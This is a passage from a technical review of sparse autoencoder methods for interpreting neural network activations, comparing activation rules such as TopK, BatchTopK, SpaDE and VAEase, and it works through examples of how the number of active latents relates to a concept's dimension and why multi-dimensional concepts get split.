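| JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Any number |
| TopK | In one or more pyramids that widen from a common corner | At most $k$ |

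A ReLU latent is active whenever its score is positive, regardless of the other latents' scores. A TopK latent is active only if its score is positive and among the $k$ highest. If the encoder has no biases, the set of active latents depends only on the activation's direction, not its length.

Hindupur and colleagues describe training as two nested problems. The outer problem is to find atoms that keep the reconstruction error and the penalty low. The inner problem is to compute the latent values, which the encoder does with a single projection. Classical sparse coding, the older method that SAEs approximate, instead searches for the best latent values for each input. An SAE can only use the values its encoder produces, so the activation rule restricts the solutions that training can reach.

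They conclude that each rule suits only some kinds of data. For a latent to be active for only one concept, the region where it is active has to match the region the concept occupies. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. TopK suits concepts that lie in different directions and all need the same number of latents.

This analysis shows what a rule permits but doesn't predict what training will produce. ReLU allows any number of active latents, but nothing in its constraint set ties that number to a concept's dimension, so the connection has to come from the data and the penalty.

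### Five clusters of different dimension

Hindupur and colleagues tested whether the number of active latents follows a concept's dimension, using five Gaussian clusters in a 128-dimensional space to represent five concepts. The clusters occupied nested subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, each containing all the smaller ones. Each cluster had the same variance in every direction of its subspace, and all five had the same total variance. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on about 22 million points, using a range of sparsity settings for each activation rule.

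TopK used the same number of active latents for every cluster, and its error rose with the cluster's dimension. The error is a percentage of the cluster's variance, so always predicting the cluster's centre would give 100%. It fell below 20% only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, for example at $k = 8$ for the six-dimensional cluster.

The threshold is approximate because the researchers tested only powers of two for $k$, from 4 to 256. Each cluster's dimension is two less than a power of two. For the 126-dimensional cluster, the error could have crossed 20% at any $k$ between 64 and 128.

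A fixed budget also may not explain the whole failure. Suppose a dictionary has a positive and a negative atom along each of the 126 axes, which takes 252 of the 512 latents. Because the subspaces are nested, the same atoms can serve all five clusters. If we ignore the clusters' different centres, the half of a point's coordinates with the largest magnitudes contains about 93% of its variance on average. TopK with $k = 64$ could then reach an error of about 7% on the largest cluster. The trained SAE's error was above 20%, so training probably did not find a dictionary this good.

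ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, though to differing extents. Their error stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings.

The same simple dictionary shows why the penalty can produce this result. Let each cluster have a total variance of 1, and let each active latent add $\lambda$ to the loss. Activating a latent removes the squared value of one coordinate from the error, so it reduces the loss only if that square is greater than $\lambda$. In a $d$-dimensional cluster, the average active count is then

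$$d \cdot P\!\left(|Z| > \sqrt{\lambda d}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The table gives the result for three penalties.

| Subspace dimension | $\lambda = 0.0001$ | $\lambda = 0.005$ | $\lambda = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 14 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| 30 | 29 | 21 | 13 |
| 62 | 58 | 36 | 16 |
| 126 | 115 | 54 | 14 |

With a very weak penalty, the number of active latents nearly equals the dimension. With a stronger one, it rises more slowly than the dimension, and at $\lambda = 0.02$ the largest cluster gets fewer latents than the second largest. This happens because a cluster with more dimensions has less variance in each of them, so more of its coordinates are too small to outweigh the penalty for activating a latent.

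Trained SAEs may not follow this calculation exactly, but it shows that an active count can adapt to a concept and still be wrong. The result also depends heavily on the clusters having equal variances. The curve in six directions described earlier has variances from 0.30 down to 0.075. As the penalty increases, an SAE would drop the weak directions first, so its active count would reflect the number of strong directions rather than the subspace dimension. Choosing the penalty is then much like choosing a variance threshold for PCA.

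### Distances and sparsemax

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to allow both a varying active count and more flexible regions. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in the activation space. The latent's score is higher when the activation is closer to this point:

$$v_i = -\beta\lVert x - w_i\rVert^2$$

All latents share one learned scale $\beta$. The activation rule, sparsemax, then projects the scores onto the probability simplex, the set of vectors whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. For three latents, the simplex is a triangle, with one latent active at each corner, two along each edge and three in the interior. In general, sparsemax can activate any number of latents, from one to all of them.

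To compute the projection, we subtract the same number $\tau$ from every score and set negative results to zero:

$$z_i = \max(v_i - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \tau = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} v_j - 1}{|A|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of active latents. To find it, we start with all the latents, remove those whose results are negative, recalculate $\tau$, and repeat until no results are negative.

For the scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.1), using all three latents gives $\tau = (1.6 - 1)/3 = 0.2$, which makes the third output negative. Using only the first two gives $\tau = (1.5 - 1)/2 = 0.25$ and the output (0.65, 0.35, 0), so two latents are active.

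If we raise the first score to 1.8, the scores become (1.8, 0.6, 0.1). With all three latents, $\tau = 0.5$, so we remove the third. With two, $\tau = 0.7$, so we remove the second. With only the first, $\tau = 0.8$, and the output is (1, 0, 0). A single latent is active whenever the highest score exceeds the next by at least 1.

SpaDE's scores are never positive, but adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the output, because $\tau$ shifts by the same amount. The first example therefore also gives SpaDE's output when $\beta = 1$ and an activation's squared distances from three prototypes are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. If we halve $\beta$, the output becomes about (0.52, 0.37, 0.12) and all three latents are active. If we instead multiply $\beta$ by four, only the first is active. The number of active latents therefore depends on $\beta$ as well as on the activation's position.

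Although SpaDE uses distances, its encoder is close to a standard one. Expanding the square gives

$$v_i = 2\beta\, w_i\cdot x - \beta\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - \beta\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every latent, so it doesn't affect the output. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a bias that depends on the prototype's length. Hindupur and colleagues similarly show that SpaDE behaves exactly like a ReLU encoder as long as the set of active latents stays the same. The main difference is that SpaDE's latents compete, which confines each latent to an area around its prototype.

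### How close the match was

For one choice of hyperparameters, SpaDE's number of active latents almost equaled the subspace dimension of each of the five clusters. The researchers knew the true dimensions in this experiment, so they could see which setting matched them. With real activations, they would need another way to choose the setting.

The match also can't mean that SpaDE rebuilds each cluster exactly with one latent per dimension. Because the latents' values sum to 1, two active latents can only produce points on the line between their atoms, and three can only produce points in a plane. Covering a six-dimensional cluster therefore takes seven latents. The extra latent is negligible for 126 dimensions but not for a concept with one or two.

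One likely reason a single $\beta$ gives different counts is that distances become more alike in higher dimensions. For two random points from a cluster with total variance 1, the squared distance averages 2 in any dimension, but its standard deviation is about 1.15 in six dimensions and 0.25 in 126. If the prototypes are spread out like the data, a point in the largest cluster is almost equally far from many of them, so many scores stay close enough to the highest one to remain active. This explanation assumes the clusters have equal total variances. If we shrank the six-dimensional cluster and its prototypes towards its centre, the gaps between scores would shrink and more latents would be active, even though the dimension had not changed.

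With SpaDE, latents assigned to different clusters were also almost never active together, in both a sparse and a dense setting. With ReLU and JumpReLU, this was true only in the sparse setting.

### Separating clusters that others surround

A second experiment examined where latents are active. Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters around the origin of a plane, 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units away. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on every point of a cluster and on no other points.

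ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. A single ReLU latent is active on one side of a line. Because the outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, any side that contains an inner cluster also contains an outer one, which limits the latent's F1 on an inner cluster to about 0.67. SpaDE reached 1 on both.

TopK did rather poorly on both, although the clusters lie in different directions and should suit it. The shape of the permitted regions did not predict what training found here. SpaDE split one cluster between two groups of latents, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that its latents can become too specialised if sparsity is set too aggressively.

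### A small grammar and an image model

Hindupur and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar and treated parts of speech as concepts. The transformer's activations had 128 entries, and the SAEs had 256 latents. The parts of speech needed different numbers of principal components to capture 99% of their variance, and TopK accordingly needed a different $k$ for each to bring the error below 5%.

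SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1, while the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower and peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. The other SAEs had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers chose their best results from a range of settings but reused SpaDE's penalty from the artificial clusters. It is encouraging that the reused penalty still separated parts of speech, but this does not show that the number of active latents still matched their dimensions.

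The component counts also reflect more than the part of speech. A noun's activation can represent which noun it is and its position in the sentence, and SpaDE's latents did distinguish positions.

The image experiment used DINOv2, a vision model, and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with about 1,500 images each. Each image gave 261 activations, and training passed over them 50 times, or about 200 million activations in total. SpaDE had the most selective latents in every class and reached an F1 of 1 for four of them: tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Some of its latents were active on parts of objects, such as a dog's ears, paws or snout. Many latents in the other SAEs were active together across classes, while in SpaDE this was limited to certain pairs.

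These results measure how well latents distinguish classes. They do not compare the number of active latents with the dimension of each class, so they offer little evidence that the number adapts. The dictionaries also had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 entries in an activation of this model. It is unknown whether SpaDE's prototypes would cover the data as well in the much wider dictionaries that researchers use for language models.

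### Active on one point or across a concept

An SAE can activate the right number of latents on each input but a different group each time. If four latents are active on every point of a four-dimensional cluster, they may be the same four throughout, or different sets of four from the same ten latents. One fixed group of latents represents the concept only in the first case.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, measured how many latents an autoencoder uses across a whole concept. For each subspace or manifold, they averaged the size of each latent's value over test points, then split the latents into active and inactive groups. Their first dataset had three linear subspaces of dimension 4 in a 40-dimensional space. The second had four curved manifolds, of dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10, in a 100-dimensional space. For TopK, they set $k$ to the largest dimension in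 each dataset.

| Method | Linear subspaces (true: 4, 4, 4) | Curved manifolds (true: 5, 5, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the sum of values | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| SAE with a logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| Variational autoencoder | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

TopK with $k = 4$ allowed the correct number of active latents for every point in the linear dataset, but it still used seven to ten latents across each subspace. According to Lu and colleagues, it failed to find a consistent set of latents for each subspace. All methods had negligible reconstruction error, so low error does not show that an autoencoder has found the correct dimension.

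VAEase, the method they propose, is a modified variational autoencoder. The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs an average $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random value $z_i$ drawn from that distribution. The loss charges for informative latents but not for latents that contain only standard noise, with $\sigma_i = 1$. The decoder has to block this noise, and once it blocks a latent for some inputs, it tends to block it for all of them. That explains why the ordinary version used 13 latents for every subspace, close to the total of 12. VAEase gives the decoder

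$$\tilde z_i = (1 - \sigma_i)\, z_i$$

A latent that contains only noise becomes zero, while one with a small spread passes through almost unchanged. So different inputs can use different latents without the noise disturbing the reconstruction.

Lu and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a vanishing noise level in the decoder, the best possible VAEase solution uses exactly as many latents as each manifold has dimensions. The proof has three restrictions that matter here:

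- It concerns the best solution, and training may not find it.
- The dictionary needs at least as many latents as the dimensions of all the manifolds added together.
- It must be possible to flatten each manifold smoothly into an ordinary space of the same dimension, which rules out a closed circle such as the weekdays.

This proof uses the manifold dimension because one latent can trace a winding curve if the decoder is nonlinear. For a standard SAE, the subspace dimension matters instead. The two dimensions are equal for flat subspaces, so the linear dataset is the more relevant test for interpretability.

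The researchers also trained the methods on about 2.1 million activations from a small Pythia language model. VAEase had an error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active latents, while TopK had an error of 45.1 with 30. VAEase therefore described the activations more compactly, but their true dimensions are unknown, and an average over all activations does not show how many latents any one concept uses.

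### Inputs with several concepts

Every artificial input in these experiments belongs to one cluster or manifold, apart from any chance overlap. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts. The number of active latents is therefore easy to interpret, because every active latent must be used for the one concept present. In a language model, the number is a total over all the concepts in the activation, so it does not give the dimension of any one of them.

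SpaDE has another difficulty with such inputs because its latents' values sum to 1. Suppose a weekday and a temperature have perpendicular vectors of length 1, each vector is both the prototype and the atom of its own latent, and $\beta = 1$. If only the weekday is present, its latent has a value of 1 and the reconstruction is correct. If both are present, the activation is equally far from both prototypes, so each latent has a value of 0.5 and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

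Hindupur and colleagues prove that values that sum to 1 can represent any sparse combination of atoms if we rescale the data and add a zero atom to take up the remaining weight. But the proof does not show that the encoder will find these values. SpaDE would have to assign the right weight to the zero atom based only on distances.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study overlapping concepts in a follow-up, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs, but not SpaDE, and did not vary the concepts' subspace dimensions, so their results bear mainly on the separability experiment. They also scored groups of latents, counting a group as active only when all its latents are active.

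A concept surrounded by others is hard for a single ReLU latent to isolate, but several together may manage it. With eight separate clusters in a plane, the best single ReLU latent for a surrounded cluster had an F1 of 0.405, while a group of seven had 0.887. For TopK, F1 rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. Each latent can exclude some of the neighbouring clusters, so that only the concept remains where all of them are active. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept if no other data lie within or on the edge of the smallest convex region around it.

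Overlap between concepts makes this harder. In a dataset of twelve partly overlapping clusters, one cluster overlapped three others. For that cluster, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.283, and the best group, which had five latents, reached only 0.626. These scores also count activity in the empty space between clusters as an error, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. With about 2 active latents, the latents shared by all points of a concept failed to distinguish it from another concept in 59% of cases for ReLU and 76% for TopK. With about 64 active latents, the shared latents excluded at least part of every other concept in roughly three-quarters of cases.

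In this dataset, overlaps are regions where a point belongs to two clusters. The follow-up therefore does not test sums of concept vectors, the case that matters most for language models. A direct test would sum points from clusters of known dimension, vary which clusters contribute, and check how much the number of active latents rises with each one. If that number followed dimension, adding a five-dimensional concept would raise it by about five, whatever other concepts were present.

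Zhang and colleagues also studied image embeddings from Imagenette and text embeddings of Yelp reviews, using image classes and star ratings as the concepts. The best group for a concept contained more latents when the SAE had more active latents on average, with mean rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.82. The size of this group therefore depends strongly on the SAE's sparsity and cannot be used to estimate the concept's dimension.

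## Does a budget that varies from input to input solve the problem?

A variable budget solves only part of the problem. It lets an SAE use more latents on activations that need more, which usually lowers the reconstruction error for the same average number of active latents. But the budget is still a total over all the concepts in an activation, so it doesn't show how many directions each concept has.

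### Sharing a budget across a batch

TopK gives every input the same number of latents. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), fixes only the average. It pools the latent values from a batch of $n$ inputs and keeps the $nk$ largest.

Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two inputs with latent values (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0). TopK keeps the two largest values from each input. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first input and one from the second. If the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, and keeping every value would rebuild both activations exactly, the total squared error is 0.51 for TopK and 0.06 for BatchTopK.

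Under this rule, the number of latents active on an input depends on the other inputs in its batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a single threshold $\theta$, the average across batches of the smallest value that BatchTopK kept. This turns the model into a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold. In the Bayesian terms of Lubana and colleagues, TopK has a separate penalty weight for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs.

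On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at the same average count. Replacing the model's activations with BatchTopK's reconstructions also damaged next-token predictions less. Compared with JumpReLU, which also lets the count vary, BatchTopK had a lower error on Gemma at average counts of 16, 32 and 64, but it damaged predictions less only at 16.

In one of these SAEs, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80. The marker at the start of every text used very few, because its activation is always the same and one latent can reconstruct it. The budget therefore varies with the content of an activation, but this result doesn't show whether it also varies with the dimension of a concept.

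BatchTopK gives an input a larger budget when more of its latent values exceed $\theta$. Doubling the strength of every concept in an activation would therefore increase the budget without adding a dimension to any concept. Keeping values above $\theta$ is the same as keeping squared values above $\lambda = \theta^2$, so the earlier table for five clusters and three penalties also applies to BatchTopK. If the clusters are equally common, the strongest penalty corresponds to an average budget of about 11 latents, with 14 for the 126-dimensional cluster and 16 for the 62-dimensional one. The weakest penalty corresponds to an average of about 44, with 115 and 58 for the same clusters. In this example, BatchTopK gives the higher-dimensional cluster more latents only if the average budget is large enough.

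### Letting latents choose their inputs

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) describes selecting latents as a matching problem. In a table with one row per token, one column per latent, and a score in every cell, the SAE can keep only $M$ cells. TopK keeps the same number of cells in every row, while Mutual Choice keeps the $M$ highest scores anywhere in the table, which makes it almost the same as BatchTopK.

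Feature Choice instead sets a quota for every column. Each latent is active on the tokens that score highest for that latent, so a token gets a large budget if it ranks near the top for many latents. The quotas are unequal because some latents are naturally more common than others. If $i$ is a latent's rank by frequency, its quota is

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

For SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde estimates $\alpha \approx 1$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$, which gives the most common latent about 14 times the quota of the hundredth most common. SAEs with these quotas scored more than 10% better than SAEs with equal quotas on loss recovered, which measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations.

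Both of Ayonrinde's methods also recovered more of the loss than TopK at the same average number of active latents. Feature Choice left no latents permanently inactive, compared with 7% in a TopK SAE with 16 million latents. This follows almost directly from its rule that every latent must fill its quota.

A quota determines how often a latent is active, not how many latents a concept gets. A three-dimensional concept that occurs in 1% of tokens might need three latents with quotas of 1% each, but so would three one-dimensional concepts that each occur in 1% of tokens.

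Ayonrinde also acknowledges that these methods, like TopK, assume larger values matter more. But a small value can be important in a particular context, so the methods could miss low-variance directions that later layers amplify.

### Predicting the budget from a text's complexity

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, choose the budget before selecting any latents. They had the language model GPT-4.1 mini rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10, and trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at a passage's last token. With their default settings, a predicted rating $c$ gives the budget

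$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10\,-\,0.5)}}$$

Ratings of 1, 5 and 9 give 45, 170 and 295 latents. The SAE then keeps the $k$ largest values, as in TopK.

The rating covers vocabulary, sentence structure, density of ideas, specialist knowledge, logical structure and reliance on context. The number of distinct concepts is one of many criteria, and none concerns how many directions a concept needs. The prompt "Two days from Monday is" would probably get a low rating, although the model represents weekdays in two dimensions. A dense legal sentence could get a high rating even if each of its concepts had a single direction.

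Yao and colleagues report lower reconstruction errors than TopK at comparable active counts across eight language models. It is less clear that adapting the budget caused this improvement. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, they varied the steepness of the curve, which is 6 in the formula above:

| Steepness | Range of $k$ | Average $k$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
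| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |

The range of budgets became about three times as wide, and the average budget grew too, but the explained variance hardly changed. In another test, raising the maximum budget from 320 to 640 increased the average from 214 to 415 and the explained variance from 0.743 to 0.789. The total number of latents used therefore seems to matter more than how AdaptiveK distributes them between simple and complex texts. Part of AdaptiveK's advantage over TopK may come from other differences in training, such as its additional penalty on latent values.

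The small amount of training data also limits the comparison. Yao and colleagues trained all the SAEs on 250,000 activations, about 15 for each of the 16,384 latents. They note that a standard SAE benchmark uses 500 million tokens. The ranking of the methods could change with that much data.

### Adding one atom at a time

Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from sparse coding, selects atoms in sequence. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) turns it into an SAE encoder. The residual $r$ is the part of the activation that the SAE has not yet explained, and it starts as the activation minus a learned constant. At each step, the encoder chooses the atom $D_j$ that best matches the residual and subtracts its contribution:

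$$j = \arg\max_i\; D_i\cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (D_j\cdot r)\,D_j$$

If the atoms have length one, the new residual is perpendicular to the chosen atom, and the squared error falls by $(D_j\cdot r)^2$. An extra step therefore can't increase the error.

TopK, by contrast, selects all its latents at once, as *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Suppose two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an activation of length one lies along one of them. If the encoder uses the atoms as its weights, the two latents score 1 and 0.9, and TopK with $k = 2$ may select both. Matching pursuit selects the correct atom first, which leaves a residual of zero.

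The encoder normally takes the same number of steps, $T$, for every input, so $T$ is an upper limit on the active count. Researchers can change this limit without retraining the SAE. They could also vary the budget between inputs by stopping once the residual is small enough, which would give more latents to inputs that are harder to reconstruct. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the error falls with every added step, whereas SAEs trained with a fixed $k$ often get worse when $k$ changes after training. The budget is therefore more flexible, but this doesn't show that it matches the dimension of a concept.

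The method is mainly for representing hierarchies, such as "animal" and the kinds of animal. It suits networks in which the direction of a general concept is perpendicular to those of its subtypes, while the subtypes' directions may overlap. In tests on artificial hierarchies, it was the only method that preserved both the similarities between subtypes and the separation between levels.

### Active dimensions that depend on the input

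VAEase, the modified variational autoencoder described above, also lets the active count vary, but it doesn't select the largest values. Lu and colleagues show with a linear decoder why its gate keeps latents available. The noise in latent $j$ adds a term to the loss that is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2(1-\sigma_j)^2\,\lVert D_j\rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the decoder's noise variance, which shrinks towards zero during successful training. An unneeded latent has $\sigma_j = 1$, so its term is zero. An ordinary variational autoencoder lacks the factor $(1-\sigma_j)^2$, so the term for an unneeded latent grows without limit as $\gamma$ shrinks, unless the atom $D_j$, which all inputs share, also shrinks to zero. An input gets a larger budget if reconstructing it accurately requires more latents with a small spread.

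The theorem that matches the number of active latents in VAEase to the manifold dimension also assumes a limit on how quickly the encoder's mean and the decoder's output can change. The manifolds may overlap. The theorem covers only the number of active latents, so different latents could be active in different parts of the same manifold.

The theorem is much harder to apply to activations that are sums of several concepts. If there are 100 one-dimensional concepts and exactly three are present on any input, there are 161,700 possible combinations, and each fills its own three-dimensional region. Their dimensions add up to 485,100, so the theorem applies only if the dictionary has at least that many latents. A dictionary that adds atoms together needs only 100. Even with enough latents, each combination would have three active latents under the theorem, the same number as a single three-dimensional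 concept.

Lu and colleagues also tested VAEase on images from a generator they had trained on handwritten digits. The generator took 16 random numbers as input, so its images could vary in at most 16 dimensions. VAEase used an average of 14.9 latents on these images. Two estimators based on diffusion models, another kind of image generator, estimated 106 and 170 dimensions. On text embeddings of Yelp reviews, VAEase had an error of 0.187 with an average of 16.7 active latents, while TopK had an error of 0.217 with 30.

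These results show that VAEase compresses data efficiently. But SAEs used for interpretability usually have more latents than the activation has entries, whereas VAEase had only 300 for language-model activations with 512 entries and 512 for text embeddings with 768. Lu and colleagues did not examine whether VAEase's latents were interpretable.

### Three concepts or one?

Suppose an activation has components of 3, 2 and 1 along three perpendicular atoms of length one. Matching pursuit reduces the squared error from 14 to 5, then to 1, and finally to 0. The components could be the strengths of three one-dimensional concepts, such as the text's language, topic and tone, or the coordinates of a single three-dimensional concept. Both cases need the same three latents, with the same values and the same reconstruction error. AdaptiveK might give them different budgets if the texts had different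 complexity ratings, but this would be a mistake because both need three latents.

Three active latents could also represent a one-dimensional concept together with a two-dimensional one. The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of active latents. With 30, there are 5,604 possible lists of concept dimensions, one for each way to write 30 as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. This total doesn't include the different ways to assign latents to concepts.

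The average count over many inputs doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Compare three one-dimensional concepts that each occur independently on 10% of inputs with a single three-dimensional concept that occurs on 10%. If the three-dimensional concept always activates all three of its latents, the counts are distributed as follows:

| Active latents | Three separate concepts | One three-dimensional concept |
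|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% of inputs | 90% of inputs |
| 1 | 24.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average count | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The averages are equal, but the distributions differ because separate concepts often activate one latent alone, whereas the latents of the three-dimensional concept are always active together. Researchers can therefore learn more from which latents are active together across many inputs than from how many are active on any one input.

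Even this evidence fails if the separate concepts always occur in the same texts. The remaining evidence is how the latents' values vary together. If the three values are statistically independent whenever the latents are active, they are three one-dimensional concepts under Engels and colleagues' definition. If the values always lie on a curved patch of a sphere, no rotation makes them independent, so they count as one concept. Both cases can have the same active latents on every input, so the number of active latents can't distinguish them.

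## Why does a dictionary of single directions split a multi-dimensional concept?

An SAE has to split a multi-dimensional concept if too few latents can be active at once to span the concept's subspace. Even when enough can be active, a penalty on the sum of the latents' values can favour splitting, because atoms that point close to an activation can reconstruct it with a smaller sum. Neither explanation fully accounts for splitting in TopK SAEs. Some splits also follow real distinctions between finer concepts.

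*Feature splitting* originally described a difference between two dictionaries, in which one latent of a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents of a larger one. The term comes from Bricken and colleagues' work in 2023, which *Tree SAE* (2026) also cites for the observation that splitting gets worse as SAEs grow. Zhang and colleagues define it by the inputs on which each latent is active. If $\theta$ is this set for the broad latent and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the sets for the specific ones, then

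$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \;\text{ for } j \neq l$$

The specific latents divide the broad latent's inputs among themselves with almost no overlap. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) instead defines splitting for a single dictionary. A concept splits if rebuilding all its values takes more atoms than can be active at once, so different values must use different atoms. This definition lets us relate splitting to a concept's dimension.

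### Too few active latents

Suppose a concept's activations lie on a circle of radius one and only one latent can be active. If latent values can be negative, each atom covers the points near a line through the origin. With $N$ evenly spaced lines, no point is more than an angle of $\pi/(2N)$ from the nearest line, so the largest error is

$$\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2N}\right)$$

Suppose a concept's values form a unit circle in a plane, and a dictionary approximates each point with a multiple of one atom. Each atom then covers a line through the origin, and with k evenly spaced lines the largest error is sin(π/(2k)). This is 0.105 for 15 lines and 0.098 for 16, so keeping the error within 0.1 takes 16 atoms. A standard SAE allows only nonnegative multiples, so each atom covers only a ray, and the same accuracy takes 32 atoms. Keeping the error within 0.01 would take 158 lines or 315 rays.

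If two latents can be active at once, two atoms with signed values can rebuild the circle exactly. With nonnegative values, three atoms placed 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point lies between two neighbouring atoms. Even in this minimal solution, each latent is inactive on a third of the circle, so a latent that is inactive for part of a concept doesn't prove that the dictionary uses more atoms than necessary.

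Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general lower bound. Take a concept with subspace dimension $d$ whose activations have length $t$. Let $N$ be the smallest number of atoms that can rebuild every activation to within an error $\varepsilon$, using at most $k$ atoms each time. If $k$ is less than $d$, then

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the sphere the concept covers, but not on the error. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ atoms reconstructs every point of the concept exactly. The theorem allows negative values, so an SAE with nonnegative values needs at least as many atoms.

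The proof compares areas on the sphere of possible activations. Any $k$ atoms span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, and the points within a small angle $\beta$ of that subspace form a band whose area is at most a constant times $\beta^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ of the $N$ atoms, and together their bands must cover the concept. So $N^k\beta^{d-k}$ can't fall below some fixed value, and $N$ has to grow as the permitted angle shrinks.

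The exponent, $d/k - 1$, depends only on the ratio of the concept's dimension $d$ to its budget $k$. The table shows how much the lower bound grows when the permitted error becomes ten times smaller.

| Subspace dimension | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times | a basis is enough | a basis is enough | a basis is enough |
| 4 | 1,000 times | 10 times | a basis is enough | a basis is enough |
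| 8 | 10 million times | 1,000 times | 10 times | a basis is enough |
| 16 | $10^{15}$ times | 10 million times | 1,000 times | 10 times |

The bound applies only if the concept's values fill a patch of the sphere in all $d$ dimensions. The earlier curve in six directions doesn't fill such a patch. Its points all have length one, and it is about 10.8 long. One atom can cover a stretch of about 0.2 with an error of at most 0.1, so about 54 atoms are enough. Making the error ten times smaller takes roughly ten times as many atoms, whereas the bound for a concept that fills the unit sphere in six dimensions grows by a factor of 100,000. With one active latent, how fast the number of atoms grows as the error shrinks therefore depends on the curve's manifold dimension, which is one.

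For activations that contain several concepts, Dalili and Mahdavi replace $\varepsilon$ in the bound with

$$\varepsilon + \eta + \mu s t$$

Here $\eta$ limits the length of the noise, $s$ is the largest number of concepts in one activation, and $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between directions from different concepts. These terms weaken the bound considerably. With ten concepts of length one, a largest cosine of 0.05, a permitted error of 0.1 and no noise, the total is 0.6, so the base of the power falls from 10 to 1.7. The extension also requires fewer than $d$ latents to be active for the whole activation. An SAE with 64 active latents doesn't meet this condition for a two-dimensional concept such as the weekday, so the theorem doesn't imply that it must split the weekday circle.

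### What an L1 penalty favours

Training can also favour more atoms than a concept needs. Many SAEs use an *L1 penalty*, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' absolute values. Dalili and Mahdavi analyse its effect on a single concept whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$. They add the penalty to half the squared error, allow latents to be negative, and assume that the latent values are optimal for each activation. In a standard SAE, a pair of opposite atoms would replace each signed latent.

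Take a two-dimensional concept with two perpendicular atoms of length one, a penalty weight of 0.1, and the activation (0.8, 0.6).

1. Without a penalty, the latent values would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the reconstruction would be exact.
2. The penalty makes it worthwhile to reduce each value until its coordinate has an error of 0.1. The best values are therefore 0.7 and 0.5.
3. This leaves a residual of (0.1, 0.1), which points along the diagonal. The error contributes 0.01 to the loss and the penalty contributes 0.12, for a total of 0.130.
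4. Now add an atom of length one along the diagonal. The residual has a component of 0.141 in this direction, so slightly raising the new latent's value reduces the error term at a rate of 0.141 and increases the penalty at a rate of 0.1.
5. After all three values are readjusted, the first latent has a value of 0.141, the diagonal one has 0.790, and the second has zero. The total loss is 0.099.

Two latents are active before and after the change, but the sum of their values falls from 1.2 to 0.93. An atom that pointed exactly at the activation would reduce the loss only slightly further, to 0.095.

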